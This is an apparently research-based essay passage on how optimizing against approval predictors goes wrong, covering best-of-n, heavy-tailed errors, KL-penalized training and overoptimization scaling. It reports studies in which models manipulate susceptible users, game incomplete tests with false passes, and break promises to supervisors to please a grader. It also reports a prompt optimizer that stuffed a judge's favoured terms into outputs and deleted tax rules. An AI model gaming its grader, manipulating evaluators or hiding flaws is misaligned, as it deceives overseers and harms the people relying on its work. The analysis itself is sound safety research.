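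As the number of candidates grows, expected quality changes direction at most once if average quality changes direction at most once along the ranking. The claim that this holds for any bounded measure of quality is too general. Suppose that plans in the bottom half of the ranking are bad, those between the 50th and 95th percentiles are good, those from there to the 99.99th are bad, and the top 0.01 percent are good. The chance of choosing a good plan is then 45 percent with one candidate, 74 percent with five, under 2 percent with 100, and nearly 100 percent with 100,000. Developers who saw quality fall between five and 100 candidates could not conclude that it would keep falling.

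A predictor can be accurate on average and still badly overrate the candidates that best-of-n selects. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model's accuracy by its squared error, averaged over the generator's ordinary output, and prove that best-of-n can still degrade once n passes a critical value. If the predictor scores the fragile plan 10 points too high, and that plan makes up one proposal in 10,000, it adds 10²/10,000, or 0.01, to the average squared error, the same amount as an error of a tenth of a point on every plan. A test on ordinary proposals would barely detect this, but best-of-n with 10,000 candidates would select the fragile plan more than half the time.

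Huang and colleagues also show that better selection methods can't fully solve this problem. If one in 100 of the generator's proposals is worth finding, there are cases in which every selection method that uses the same generator and predictor falls short of those designs by at least 2.5 times the predictor's typical error.

### Heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model a predictor's score as quality plus an independent error. They show that the effect of selecting for higher scores depends on whether the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve would predict. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound as the score required for selection rises. If the error has a heavy tail and quality a much lighter one, expected quality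 falls back to that of an average, unselected design, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

Suppose quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³. A plan that scores 4 is on average 1.4 points better than an ordinary plan. This average advantage falls to 0.4 points for a plan that scores 10 and 0.04 for one that scores 100. A score of 100 requires either an error of about 100, which occurs about once in a million plans, or a level of quality that never occurs, so the winner is the plan with the largest error. People who rate plans on a five-point scale can't be a hundred points wrong, so errors this large will come mostly from the predictor, and people would notice them if they looked.

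KL divergence gives poor protection against heavy-tailed errors. In the same example, one plan in a billion has an error above 1,000. A generator that produced such plans one time in 1,000, and otherwise behaved as before, would raise the average score by about 1.5 points while diverging only 0.013 nats from the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed score, a generator can reach any average score with arbitrarily small divergence. Best-of-n is safer in this respect because it needs at least a million candidates to make a feature a million times as common.

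Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether real predictors have heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were close to normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of text were harder to classify, but the team found no clear sign of a heavy tail. They conclude that the errors are probably light-tailed too. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality would not make quality decline, so they suspect that the declines in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments came from errors related to quality.

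One of their own examples shows that light tails are not enough when error depends on quality. Suppose that the predictor is exact for very good and very bad plans, but makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on plans within one standard deviation of average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all extreme scores now belong to middling plans, since only those can get a large boost from error. Expected quality therefore never grows beyond a modest level, however high the score. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as zero, but it is one standard deviation, because the best of the middling plans need the least luck.)

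### The best flawed plan against the best sound one

Errors related to quality are easier to analyse if every design is either sound or flawed. Best-of-n then selects a sound design only if the best-scoring sound candidate scores higher than the best-scoring flawed one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) bases its analysis on this comparison, using problems whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming.

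Going from one candidate to two helps if a random sound design outscores a random flawed one more than half the time. With very many candidates, the outcome depends on whether sound or flawed designs have the stronger upper tail of scores. These two conditions give four combinations, which match the regimes that Khalaf and colleagues found.

| | Sound designs have the stronger upper tail | Flawed designs have the stronger upper tail |
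|---|---|---|
| A sound design usually outscores a flawed one | Steady improvement | Improvement, then decline |
| A flawed design usually outscores a sound one | Decline, then improvement | Steady decline |

If both groups' scores are normal, quality improves and then declines when sound designs score higher on average but flawed ones vary more. The best flawed score catches up with the best sound one at roughly

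n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose sound transit plans average 1 point with a standard deviation of 1, and flawed plans average 0. The crossover comes at about 7 candidates if the flawed plans have a standard deviation of 1.5, about 260 if it is 1.3, and about 270,000 if it is 1.2. A small error in estimating that standard deviation would therefore make a developer's choice of how many candidates to generate badly wrong.

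The condition for decline looks realistic. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. Flawed transit plans could easily show the same pattern, since some have obvious flaws and others have flaws that good presentation hides.

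A heavy tail in the scores is harmless, or even useful, if it consists mainly of sound designs. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-n can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores as long as correct answers dominate the tail.

### Searching without limit

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a highly capable agent that knows its environment and brings about whichever attainable outcome has the highest score. Unlike a generator that draws 16 plans, this agent in effect compares all the possibilities. To withstand such a search, the scorer must contain a minimum amount of information about what its designers want.

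In their simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability s and attainable with probability a, all independently. For the chosen outcome to be safe with probability v, the scorer needs at least

(1/a) × [ v × log2(v/s) + (1−v) × log2((1−v)/(1−s)) ]

bits of information about which outcomes are safe. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the designers want 90 percent safety, the part in square brackets is about 8.5 bits. That is the cost of pointing to a safe outcome. But the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the scorer has to rank a safe one first in every situation that may arise. If any given outcome is attainable one time in a million, the total is 8.5 million bits. A comparison between two designs supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 8.5 million comparisons, which would cost as many dollars at the low end of Lambert's prices.

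In this model, random behavior can be quite safe even though few outcomes are safe, because an agent acting at random lacks the competence to bring about anything extreme. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent for an electricity grid. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a change accepted, but a very capable one rewarded for reducing outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns.

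The argument's main weakness is its assumption that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Approval predictors are useful because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by letting the scorer generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, so that *a* is the chance of attaining some member of a group. They argue that this hardly reduces the requirement, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same situations. That seems right for narrow groups, but "transit systems with some slack in the timetable" is a broad group that nearly every city could attain, and if *a* is one half, the requirement drops to 17 bits. The force of the result depends on how much of what people want follows from broad features like this one.

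The same model also supports limited optimization. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information is enough for some scorer to beat uninformed behavior, provided that the agent stays close enough to its starting point. Keeping n small is one way to stay close. But developers can't determine where to stop from this result or from the predicted verdicts, which keep rising after true quality has begun to fall.

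## Training the generator on the predictor's scores

Best-of-n selection leaves the generator unchanged, so plans for the next city come from the same distribution as plans for the last one. To make the gain last, developers can instead train the generator, adjusting its parameters so that it produces high-scoring designs more often. They can turn scores into adjustments in two ways, one of which gives the generator far more information about the predictor.

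### Two routes from score to parameters

In reinforcement learning, the generator produces a batch of plans, the predictor scores them, and the training algorithm makes plans with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. For each sampled plan y, it moves the generator's parameters in proportion to

(score(y) − baseline) × ∇ ln π(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the generator produces the plan, ∇ ln π(y) is the direction that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, and the baseline is usually an average score. The predictor supplies one number per plan. Meta used this method to train a model that writes advertisements, with a predictor fitted to past click rates.

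Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version, samples several plans for the same city, subtracts the group's average score from each plan's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 15 of 16 plans tie and one scores higher because it repeats a phrase that raises the predictor's score, that plan gets a weight of about 3.9, whether the difference is a point or a hundredth of a point. Real scores seldom tie, but a slight preference in the predictor has more effect when the plans' scores are otherwise close.

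The second route is direct differentiation. An approval predictor is a neural network, so calculus gives the slope of its score with respect to every number in the design as well as the score itself. If the generator's output is a picture, the training algorithm can pass those slopes back into the generator by the chain rule:

slope of score in parameters = (slope of score in pixels) × (slope of pixels in parameters)

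This doesn't work directly for text, because there is no continuous path from the word "bus" to the word "tram". Developers of a generator of transit designs would probably use reinforcement learning for the text and could use direct differentiation for the pictures of stations.

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. Reinforcement learning would return one score for the whole picture, while direct differentiation returns a slope for each number. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1 and the slopes average only 0.001 points in size. Moving every number by 0.004 in the direction that raises the score, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, would add roughly 786,432 × 0.001 × 0.004, or 3.1 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the predicted preference for the altered picture over the original would then be about 95 percent, although people could hardly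 see the difference.

Training seldom produces exactly this and more often produces a general style, because the generator's parameters affect all its pictures at once and cannot set each pixel freely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the predictor in *ImageReward* on 137,000 expert comparisons and used its gradient to tune an image generator. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, passed the gradient back through the generator's whole process of turning noise into a picture. With enough training, the pictures lost variety.

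Reinforcement learning can have similar effects. In *DanceGRPO* (2025), Xue, Wu and colleagues found that training against a human-preference predictor alone tended to give pictures an unnatural, "oily" look. That look is probably a predictor-fooling feature, since people notice it. Lost variety is harder to classify, because neither an evaluator nor a predictor that judges one picture at a time can detect that the generator now draws every station in the same golden evening light.

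### The penalized objective and its optimum

Neither route limits how far the generator moves. Developers commonly add a penalty for diverging from the original generator, π₀, and train for the highest value of

average score − β × KL divergence from π₀

The number β is a price in points per nat. At a β of 0.1, each nat of divergence has to bring at least a tenth of a point of average score to be worthwhile. If the generator could take any form at all, the best one would be

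π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(score(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two generators are identical.

Training therefore multiplies each plan's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the fragile timetable, which appears in one plan in 10,000, adds one point to the predicted verdict, and all other plans tie. At a β of 0.1, training multiplies its odds by e^10, or about 22,000. The odds rise from 1:9,999 to about 2.2:1, so 69 percent of the trained generator's plans have it. Best-of-n can multiply a feature's frequency by at most n, and it would need about 11,600 candidates per plan to reach the same percentage.

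| β | Factor on the odds | Share of plans with the fragile timetable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.125 | 2,981 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.99% |

The table also shows that the change is abrupt, with the feature going from rare to typical when β is halved from 0.2 to 0.1. Unlike selection, training also depends on the size of the scores, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A predictor whose score differences are too large is therefore more dangerous to train against than to select with.

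Training can also produce a combination that selection would almost never find. The fully persuasive plan from the earlier example needs 40 details, each of which the original generator gets right half the time. Suppose that each detail adds a quarter of a point to the predictor's score. At a β of 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of getting each one right by e^2.5, or about 12, so each is right 92 percent of the time. The average plan then has 37 of the details, compared with about 30 in the best of a thousand plans from the original generator, and about one plan in 23 has all 40. The divergence is 17 nats, and best-of-n would need more than 60 million candidates to reach it. The calculation does not assume that the generator represents why the details persuade people.

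The formula describes where perfect training would end. Wahi uses it as a stand-in for flexible training in general, but warns that it doesn't model how real networks learn. In reinforcement learning, a rare feature also has to appear in a sample before training can reinforce it. With batches of 64 plans, the fragile timetable appears about once every 156 batches, so a short training run might miss it. Direct differentiation doesn't need such a sample, because the slopes can point toward pictures the generator has never produced.

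### Traits that spread without being rewarded

The same formula gives the speed at which any trait spreads during training. As the developers lower β, a trait's average level changes at a rate, per unit of 1/β, equal to its covariance with the score among the generator's current plans. If a feature adds one point to the score and appears in a share p of the plans, that covariance is p × (1 − p). It is 0.0001 when one plan in 10,000 has the feature and 0.25 when half of them do, so the feature spreads 2,500 times faster at the halfway point than at the start. Developers who watch the average score would see almost no change for a long time and then a sudden rise, much as the placeholder answers in Salimi and colleagues' experiment had no effect for six passes and then took over.

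Evolutionary biologists call this kind of relation the Price equation, with reproductive success in place of the score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. The paper's first experiment uses GRPO to train a small artificial policy that stores a separate probability for each possible response. Rewards depend only on a hidden quality of the response. The researchers gave some responses a second trait that the reward ignored, and varied how strongly it correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

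So a harmful feature can spread even if it doesn't affect the predictor's scores. Suppose the transit generator's plans with clear maps also tend to have tight timetables, because both come from the way it packs stations together. Training it on a predictor that scores plans only on their maps would then tighten the timetables, even if evaluators were right to approve of the maps.

*Trait Hitchhiking* also notes that if no response displays the trait, training can't change its frequency. This holds for a policy that stores each response separately. In a neural network, plans share parameters, so an adjustment that favors one plan can also raise the probability of plans the generator has never produced.

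### Weights, prompts and libraries

A single round of best-of-n leaves nothing behind except the winning design. Training leaves a record in the weights, and the formula for the optimum shows how complete that record can be. Taking logarithms gives

score(y) = β × ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant

Anyone who had both the original generator and a perfectly trained one could therefore recover the predictor's score for any plan, up to that constant. *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) bases a training method on this identity. In this sense, a transit generator that began with soil surveys and track geometry ends up containing an approval predictor, including whatever the predictor learned from people's mistakes. That information is in how likely the generator now is to produce each plan, whether or not any part of the network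 represents a councillor.

Wahi compares optimizing a model's weights, the selection of its outputs, and the text of a persistent prompt (the instructions a system reuses for every task). Wahi argues against any fixed ranking of their danger, including one that puts weights first because they are the most flexible and training can make outputs common that were practically unreachable before. The argument uses an example with five possible outputs. The original generator produces them 50, 30, 16, 3.5 and 0.5 percent of the time, and their true quality is 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1.

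The first scorer in the example overrates the two rarest outputs. Flexible training against it raises average quality from 0.31 to a peak of about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 when β reaches 0.05. Selection peaks at 0.68 and eventually falls to 0.10, because it ends up returning only the rarest output. A restricted family of adjustments, which represents prompts of limited length, finishes at 0.60. The second scorer overrates the most common output, which is worthless. All three methods lose quality with this scorer, and the restricted one finishes at 0.04, so tightly limiting change protected the system from an error on rare outputs but not from an error on a common one.

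*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a companion field report, describes a real case of the prompt route in systems that flag faulty contract clauses and explain what is wrong with them. A language model acting as judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's, and another language model, the optimizer, rewrote the system's instructions to raise the scores. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, and the optimizer added an instruction to open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 percent to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change.

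The test suites held at most 100 cases, so the percentages are rough, and the judge was a language model following instructions instead of a predictor trained on human approval. But what the process discovered about the judge was clearly stored only in a paragraph of instructions, because no model's weights changed and the optimizer had no memory of earlier rounds. A person could read and delete that paragraph, which is harder to do with a change spread over billions of weights.

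A stored prompt can also make one error permanent. In another incident in the report, a software bug had labeled a contract compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. When the system correctly flagged the omission, the judge marked this as wrong. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the instructions, which affected every later contract.

Knowledge of what persuades people can also accumulate outside all three, in a library of saved designs like the one in Drexler's scheme. If designers save the highest-scoring plans and the generator starts from variations on them, persuasive features can build up in the plans even though the generator's weights and instructions stay fixed. Each choice among 16 plans conveys up to 4 bits, so ten rounds that each start from the last winner convey up to 40 bits, in principle enough to settle all 40 details of the fully persuasive plan. A real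 search would need more rounds, but far fewer than a trillion draws.

Practical systems often combine these methods. As Wahi notes, a prompt may make an exploit more common, selection may then favor it, and developers may later train the generator on the selected outputs, which puts the exploit into its weights. A developer who audited only the final training step would find nothing wrong with the algorithm, because the exploit came from the training data.

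### A habit that works on people, or a model of them

A trained generator may contain information about what people approve of without containing anything like a theory of people. It could have learned a habit, such as opening with station pictures, that became common because it scored well. Or it could have learned an internal model of how people judge plans, which it uses to work out what to do, even in situations where it was never rewarded. The habit and the model may produce identical output on the plans the generator trained on.

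Drexler argued in 2019 that reinforcement learning systems do not seek rewards and need not produce agents, though he thought they could still be dangerous. The update rule partly supports him, because it raises the probability of outputs that scored well even if the system has no representation of scoring. Some versions of reinforcement learning add an explicit representation by training a second network, called a critic, to predict the final score from a half-finished output. If the critic shares parameters with the generator, then part of the generator is a learned model of approval in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense. GRPO does not use a critic, so any such representation would have to develop on its own.

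In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users to test whether the models would learn to treat users differently. Some of the users responded well to manipulation. Even when only 2 percent were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly.

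This is more than a single fixed trick, because the output depends on who is reading. But it could still come from just two habits, one for users who give a certain kind of cue and one for everyone else. Adapting to the reader also requires information about the reader. A chatbot receives the user's messages, but a transit generator that receives only soil surveys and traffic counts can't distinguish a gullible council from a sceptical one. It could at most learn what works on evaluators in general.

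In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models to write programs, using an incomplete set of automatic tests to reward them and a complete set to check which solutions worked. At intervals during training, they showed their main generator, a model with 14 billion parameters, a fixed collection of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the incomplete tests would accept it and, if those tests were wrong, why. The model became able to answer these questions in that order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103 of training. Solutions that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones became persistently common only at about step 164.

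The answers also predicted the later rate of false passes. Versions of the model that produced such passes less than 5 percent of the time but did well on all three questions averaged 37 percent twenty steps later. Versions that started at 15 to 30 percent but did poorly on the questions reached only 25 percent.

A model that can answer questions about the tests may not use those answers when writing a program. To check whether it does, Beigi and colleagues identified directions in the model's internal activations that corresponded to the three abilities, and removed them while the model worked. The rate of false passes fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary programming, with no tests in view, fell only from 61 to 59 percent. The intervention also reduced partly correct solutions and increased plain failures, so it didn't affect only dishonest behavior. Still, the result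 is good evidence that the model's representation of the tests helped produce its output.

Their experiments with changed rewards are harder to interpret. When the researchers blocked some of the flaws in the tests, the model moved to the remaining flaws, but this could also happen if training reinforced a collection of separate habits. When they switched to the complete tests, false passes fell from 40 to 3 percent, but the model's answers to the three questions stayed about as good as before. After they restored the flawed tests, false passes returned to 25 percent within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Beigi and colleagues connect this quick return with the knowledge the model retained. But the habit still appeared in 3 percent of outputs, which is plenty for training to reinforce, so part of the speed can be explained without that knowledge.

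Another result suggests that a model can favor what works before it distinguishes passing the tests from solving the problem. Early in training, when the model discussed false passes, it presented them as correct solutions 82 percent of the time. By step 200 that had fallen to 14 percent, and in 74 percent of cases the model acknowledged that the solution was wrong.

### Changing what the generator believes about its grader

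A more direct test is to change only a model's information about its grader and see whether its behavior changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) runs this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards, so earning high rewards doesn't by itself make a model a reward-seeker.

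The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in program code and users who preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on this information. If each copy then uses its grader's preferred marks more often than the other copy does, the belief about the grader must have caused the difference. The users' preferences have to conflict with the grader's because a model that learns only that the grader likes double quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and use them to please the users.

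Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it then needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time if the grader they described rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

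A fixed habit of breaking or keeping promises would have given similar figures for both copies. The late version's behavior depended on information it acquired after its reinforcement learning ended, as one would expect of a model that represents its grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5, where steering the model away from an internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward.

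The evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. That could mean that Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking, or that the documents failed to change its beliefs in a usable way. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, so they warn that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous.

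Differences in training might explain why one model becomes a reward-seeker and another doesn't. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when training should favor reasoning about reward over behavior that earns reward without such reasoning. It proposes that variety in the training projects favors reward-seeking. A habit of drawing handsome stations earns reward only on transit projects, but working out what the grader rewards also helps on hospitals, bridges and advertisements, so every kind of project reinforces it. In the model, with enough variety, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it starts out very rare.

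If that is right, a design service trained on one narrow task is more likely to develop habits, while a general one is more likely to develop a model of its grader. Testing this claim requires measurements from real training runs. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a framework for making them, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

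### What would tell them apart

The programming experiments show that a generator can learn to represent the automatic grader that scores it, but those models had already been trained on a lot of text about software tests. The experiments don't establish that a generator would learn to represent the people whose approval a predictor estimates. A generator trained on track geometry would have to build any such representation from the scores alone.

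Højmark and colleagues' method suggests a way to test whether a transit generator that accepts written briefs has learned a fixed habit or a model of its evaluators. The developers could give two copies the same task, site and budget, but tell one that the panel consists of railway engineers who check every timetable for slack, and the other that it consists of councillors who read only the summary. If the generator has learned a habit, it would produce the same kind of plan for both panels. If it has learned a model of its evaluators, it would add slack to the plan for the engineers and polish the one for the councillors, without further training.

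If the generator can't take in information about people, developers can't run this test. They could instead search its internal representations for a direction that predicts the human verdict better than it predicts engineering quality, and remove that direction, as Beigi and colleagues did. If the station pictures and confident forecasts disappeared while the tunnels and timetables stayed sound, the generator had been using something like a model of approval. Developers could also ask it for a new kind of design, such as a sewer. A habit of opening with station pictures wouldn't help there, but a generator that represents evaluators as easily impressed by pictures might open with handsome drawings of the pumping house.

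None of these tests is conclusive, because a large enough set of habits, each triggered by its own cue, can imitate a model of the evaluators across any range of cases that training covered. The two behave differently outside that range, and the difference matters most when the evaluators improve. If a generator has only a habit of hiding the lack of slack in a timetable, councillors who learn to ask about slack will defeat it, at least until somebody retrains the generator. A generator that represents how the councillors judge, and is told that they now ask about slack, could move the plan's weakness to somewhere they still don't check.

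## Measurements of how quality changes as optimization increases

The examples so far have used invented numbers. A developer with a real generator and predictor needs to know how much quality will improve with further optimization, and when it will begin to decline. Measuring this directly requires people to judge outputs at many levels of optimization, with enough judgments at each level to detect small differences. This is expensive, so most researchers have used another model in place of people.

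### A large model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* established this design in 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from an earlier OpenAI project, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained predictors with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a generator against each frozen predictor and recorded how the gold score changed.

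The gold model is usually much larger than the predictors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for the predictor to capture fully.

In every setting, the predicted score kept rising while the gold score typically rose and then fell. The researchers plotted both against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, and found that two short formulas fit the gold score:

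best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

The gain is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant α describes how quickly the gain grows at first, and β describes how quickly the predictor's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and declines more gradually, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

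Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gain from best-of-n then peaks at 1.25 standard deviations, at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates. If a better predictor halves β, the peak gain doubles, but reaching the peak would take about 200 billion candidates, so in practice a developer would never see a decline.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the predictor's own scores. This is a problem for developers, who ordinarily see only those scores.

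Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so the divergence at which one method peaks can't be used to predict where the other will peak. The two methods look much more alike on a plot of gold score against predicted score. On that plot, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two scores but eventually reaches a higher gold score than best-of-n.

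Larger predictors gave better results. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the predictor's size. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for every predictor, so larger predictors improved results only through a smaller β. They attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves outputs away from the predictor's training data, so they interpret its decline with size as a steady gain in robustness.

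More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, predictors of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives an average Bradley–Terry loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Training on new comparisons reduced this loss much more than repeating old ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which took the same amount of computation as the four passes, reduced it to 0.655.

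### How much optimization the data can support

Gao, Schulman and Hilton didn't find as clean a rule for the amount of data as for the size of the predictor. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developers allow, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√( min(K, ln M) )

More optimization improves quality until the amount of data becomes the limit, after which only more data helps.

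The rule combines the two limits on selection described earlier, one set by K and the other by the data. The proof of the limit set by the data begins by counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M designs, and if a fraction p of designs suits a given task, the data say something about at most 2pM suitable ones on average. The data give no reason to expect any other design to be better than average. So no method can do better than to find the best of about 2pM random draws. For any positive t, a short calculation bounds the average of that maximum by ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of quality. This is the expression behind the limit set by K, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the two limits together give

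gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)) )

Aouad and colleagues describe a way for developers to come close to this limit. The developers pick about √(2M) designs and compare every pair, which uses roughly M comparisons and produces a complete ranking. For each new task, they choose the highest-ranked design that suits it. The gain is about σ × √(2 ln(p√(2M))) if K is large enough. Since ln √M is half of ln M, this falls short of the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2 when M is large. The same approach works with noisy judgments if the developers rank designs by the share of comparisons each one wins.

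The team tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and predictors of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each, and paired the responses into as many as 300,000 comparisons. They scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each amount of data, they found the number of candidates, n, at which the gold score peaked.

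When the labels always matched the gold score, the square root of ln M accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gain (R²). For the smallest predictor with best-of-n selection, R² was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for growth in proportion to √M and 0.571 for growth in proportion to M. When the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels, R² fell to about 0.95 or 0.96.

These results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Each fit used only ten amounts of data, and for the smallest predictor, ln M without the square root fitted almost as well, at 0.990. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger predictors with noise-free labels.

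For best-of-n, K is close to ln n − 1, so keeping K in step with ln M means increasing n in proportion to M. Doubling the data therefore supports roughly twice as many candidates. In the earlier example, with 1,000 comparisons and p at 1 percent, selection reached the limit set by the data at about 55 candidates and 2.47 standard deviations. The limit rises to about 110 candidates and 2.73 standard deviations with 2,000 comparisons, and to about 220 candidates and 2.96 standard deviations with 4,000.

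The one-for-one rule comes from the upper limit. In the all-pairs scheme, the useful number of candidates grows only in proportion to √M, so doubling the data would multiply that number by about 1.4. In both cases, further improvement requires steeply increasing amounts of data. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the gain by only 41 percent.

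The theory doesn't explain why quality falls after the peak. In Aouad and colleagues' mathematical model, the predictor gives each design its average quality given the data, so optimizing harder can stop improving quality but cannot reduce it. The declines that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured must come from predictors that don't meet this ideal. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a generator. For their second method, they reweighted the sampled responses using the formula for the penalized optimum, and they leave training and human preferences to later work.

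### Accuracy as a guide to usefulness

Optimizing against several predictors to find the best one takes a lot of resources, so developers usually compare the predictors' accuracy on a fixed set of test comparisons. This works well if quality and predictor error are independent and normally distributed, because accuracy then determines what share of the predicted gain is real. If a predictor ranks 75 percent of pairs correctly, half of the predicted gain is real. The share is about nine tenths at 90 percent accuracy and about one tenth at 60 percent.

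In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how closely a reward model's accuracy tracks the results of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models, reversing a different share of the labels for each, and used each model in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gold model's score after optimization was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Predictors of similar accuracy could behave very differently under optimization. Scores hardly declined with one gold model, but with another they declined for nearly every predictor.

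For reinforcement learning, the predictor's accuracy on test pairs was most informative when the better response in each pair was among the best available. This makes sense because a trained generator produces mostly high-scoring responses, and the predictor has to tell those apart.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in a larger set of models. In most categories of its benchmark, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 selection. In reinforcement learning with 17 of the models, those that scored from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark trained similarly good generators. Some of the highest-scoring models barely improved the generator, because they came from a different base model than the generator or had been trained on different prompts.

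A less accurate predictor can improve a generator faster than a more accurate one. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow whenever the predictor gives nearly equal scores to the generator's likely outputs. To test this, they moved a gold model's scores closer together without changing their order. The compressed model still ranked every pair correctly, but it improved the generator more slowly than predictors that ranked only about two thirds of the generator's output pairs correctly. With longer training, however, the gains from those less accurate predictors ended sooner and could reverse.

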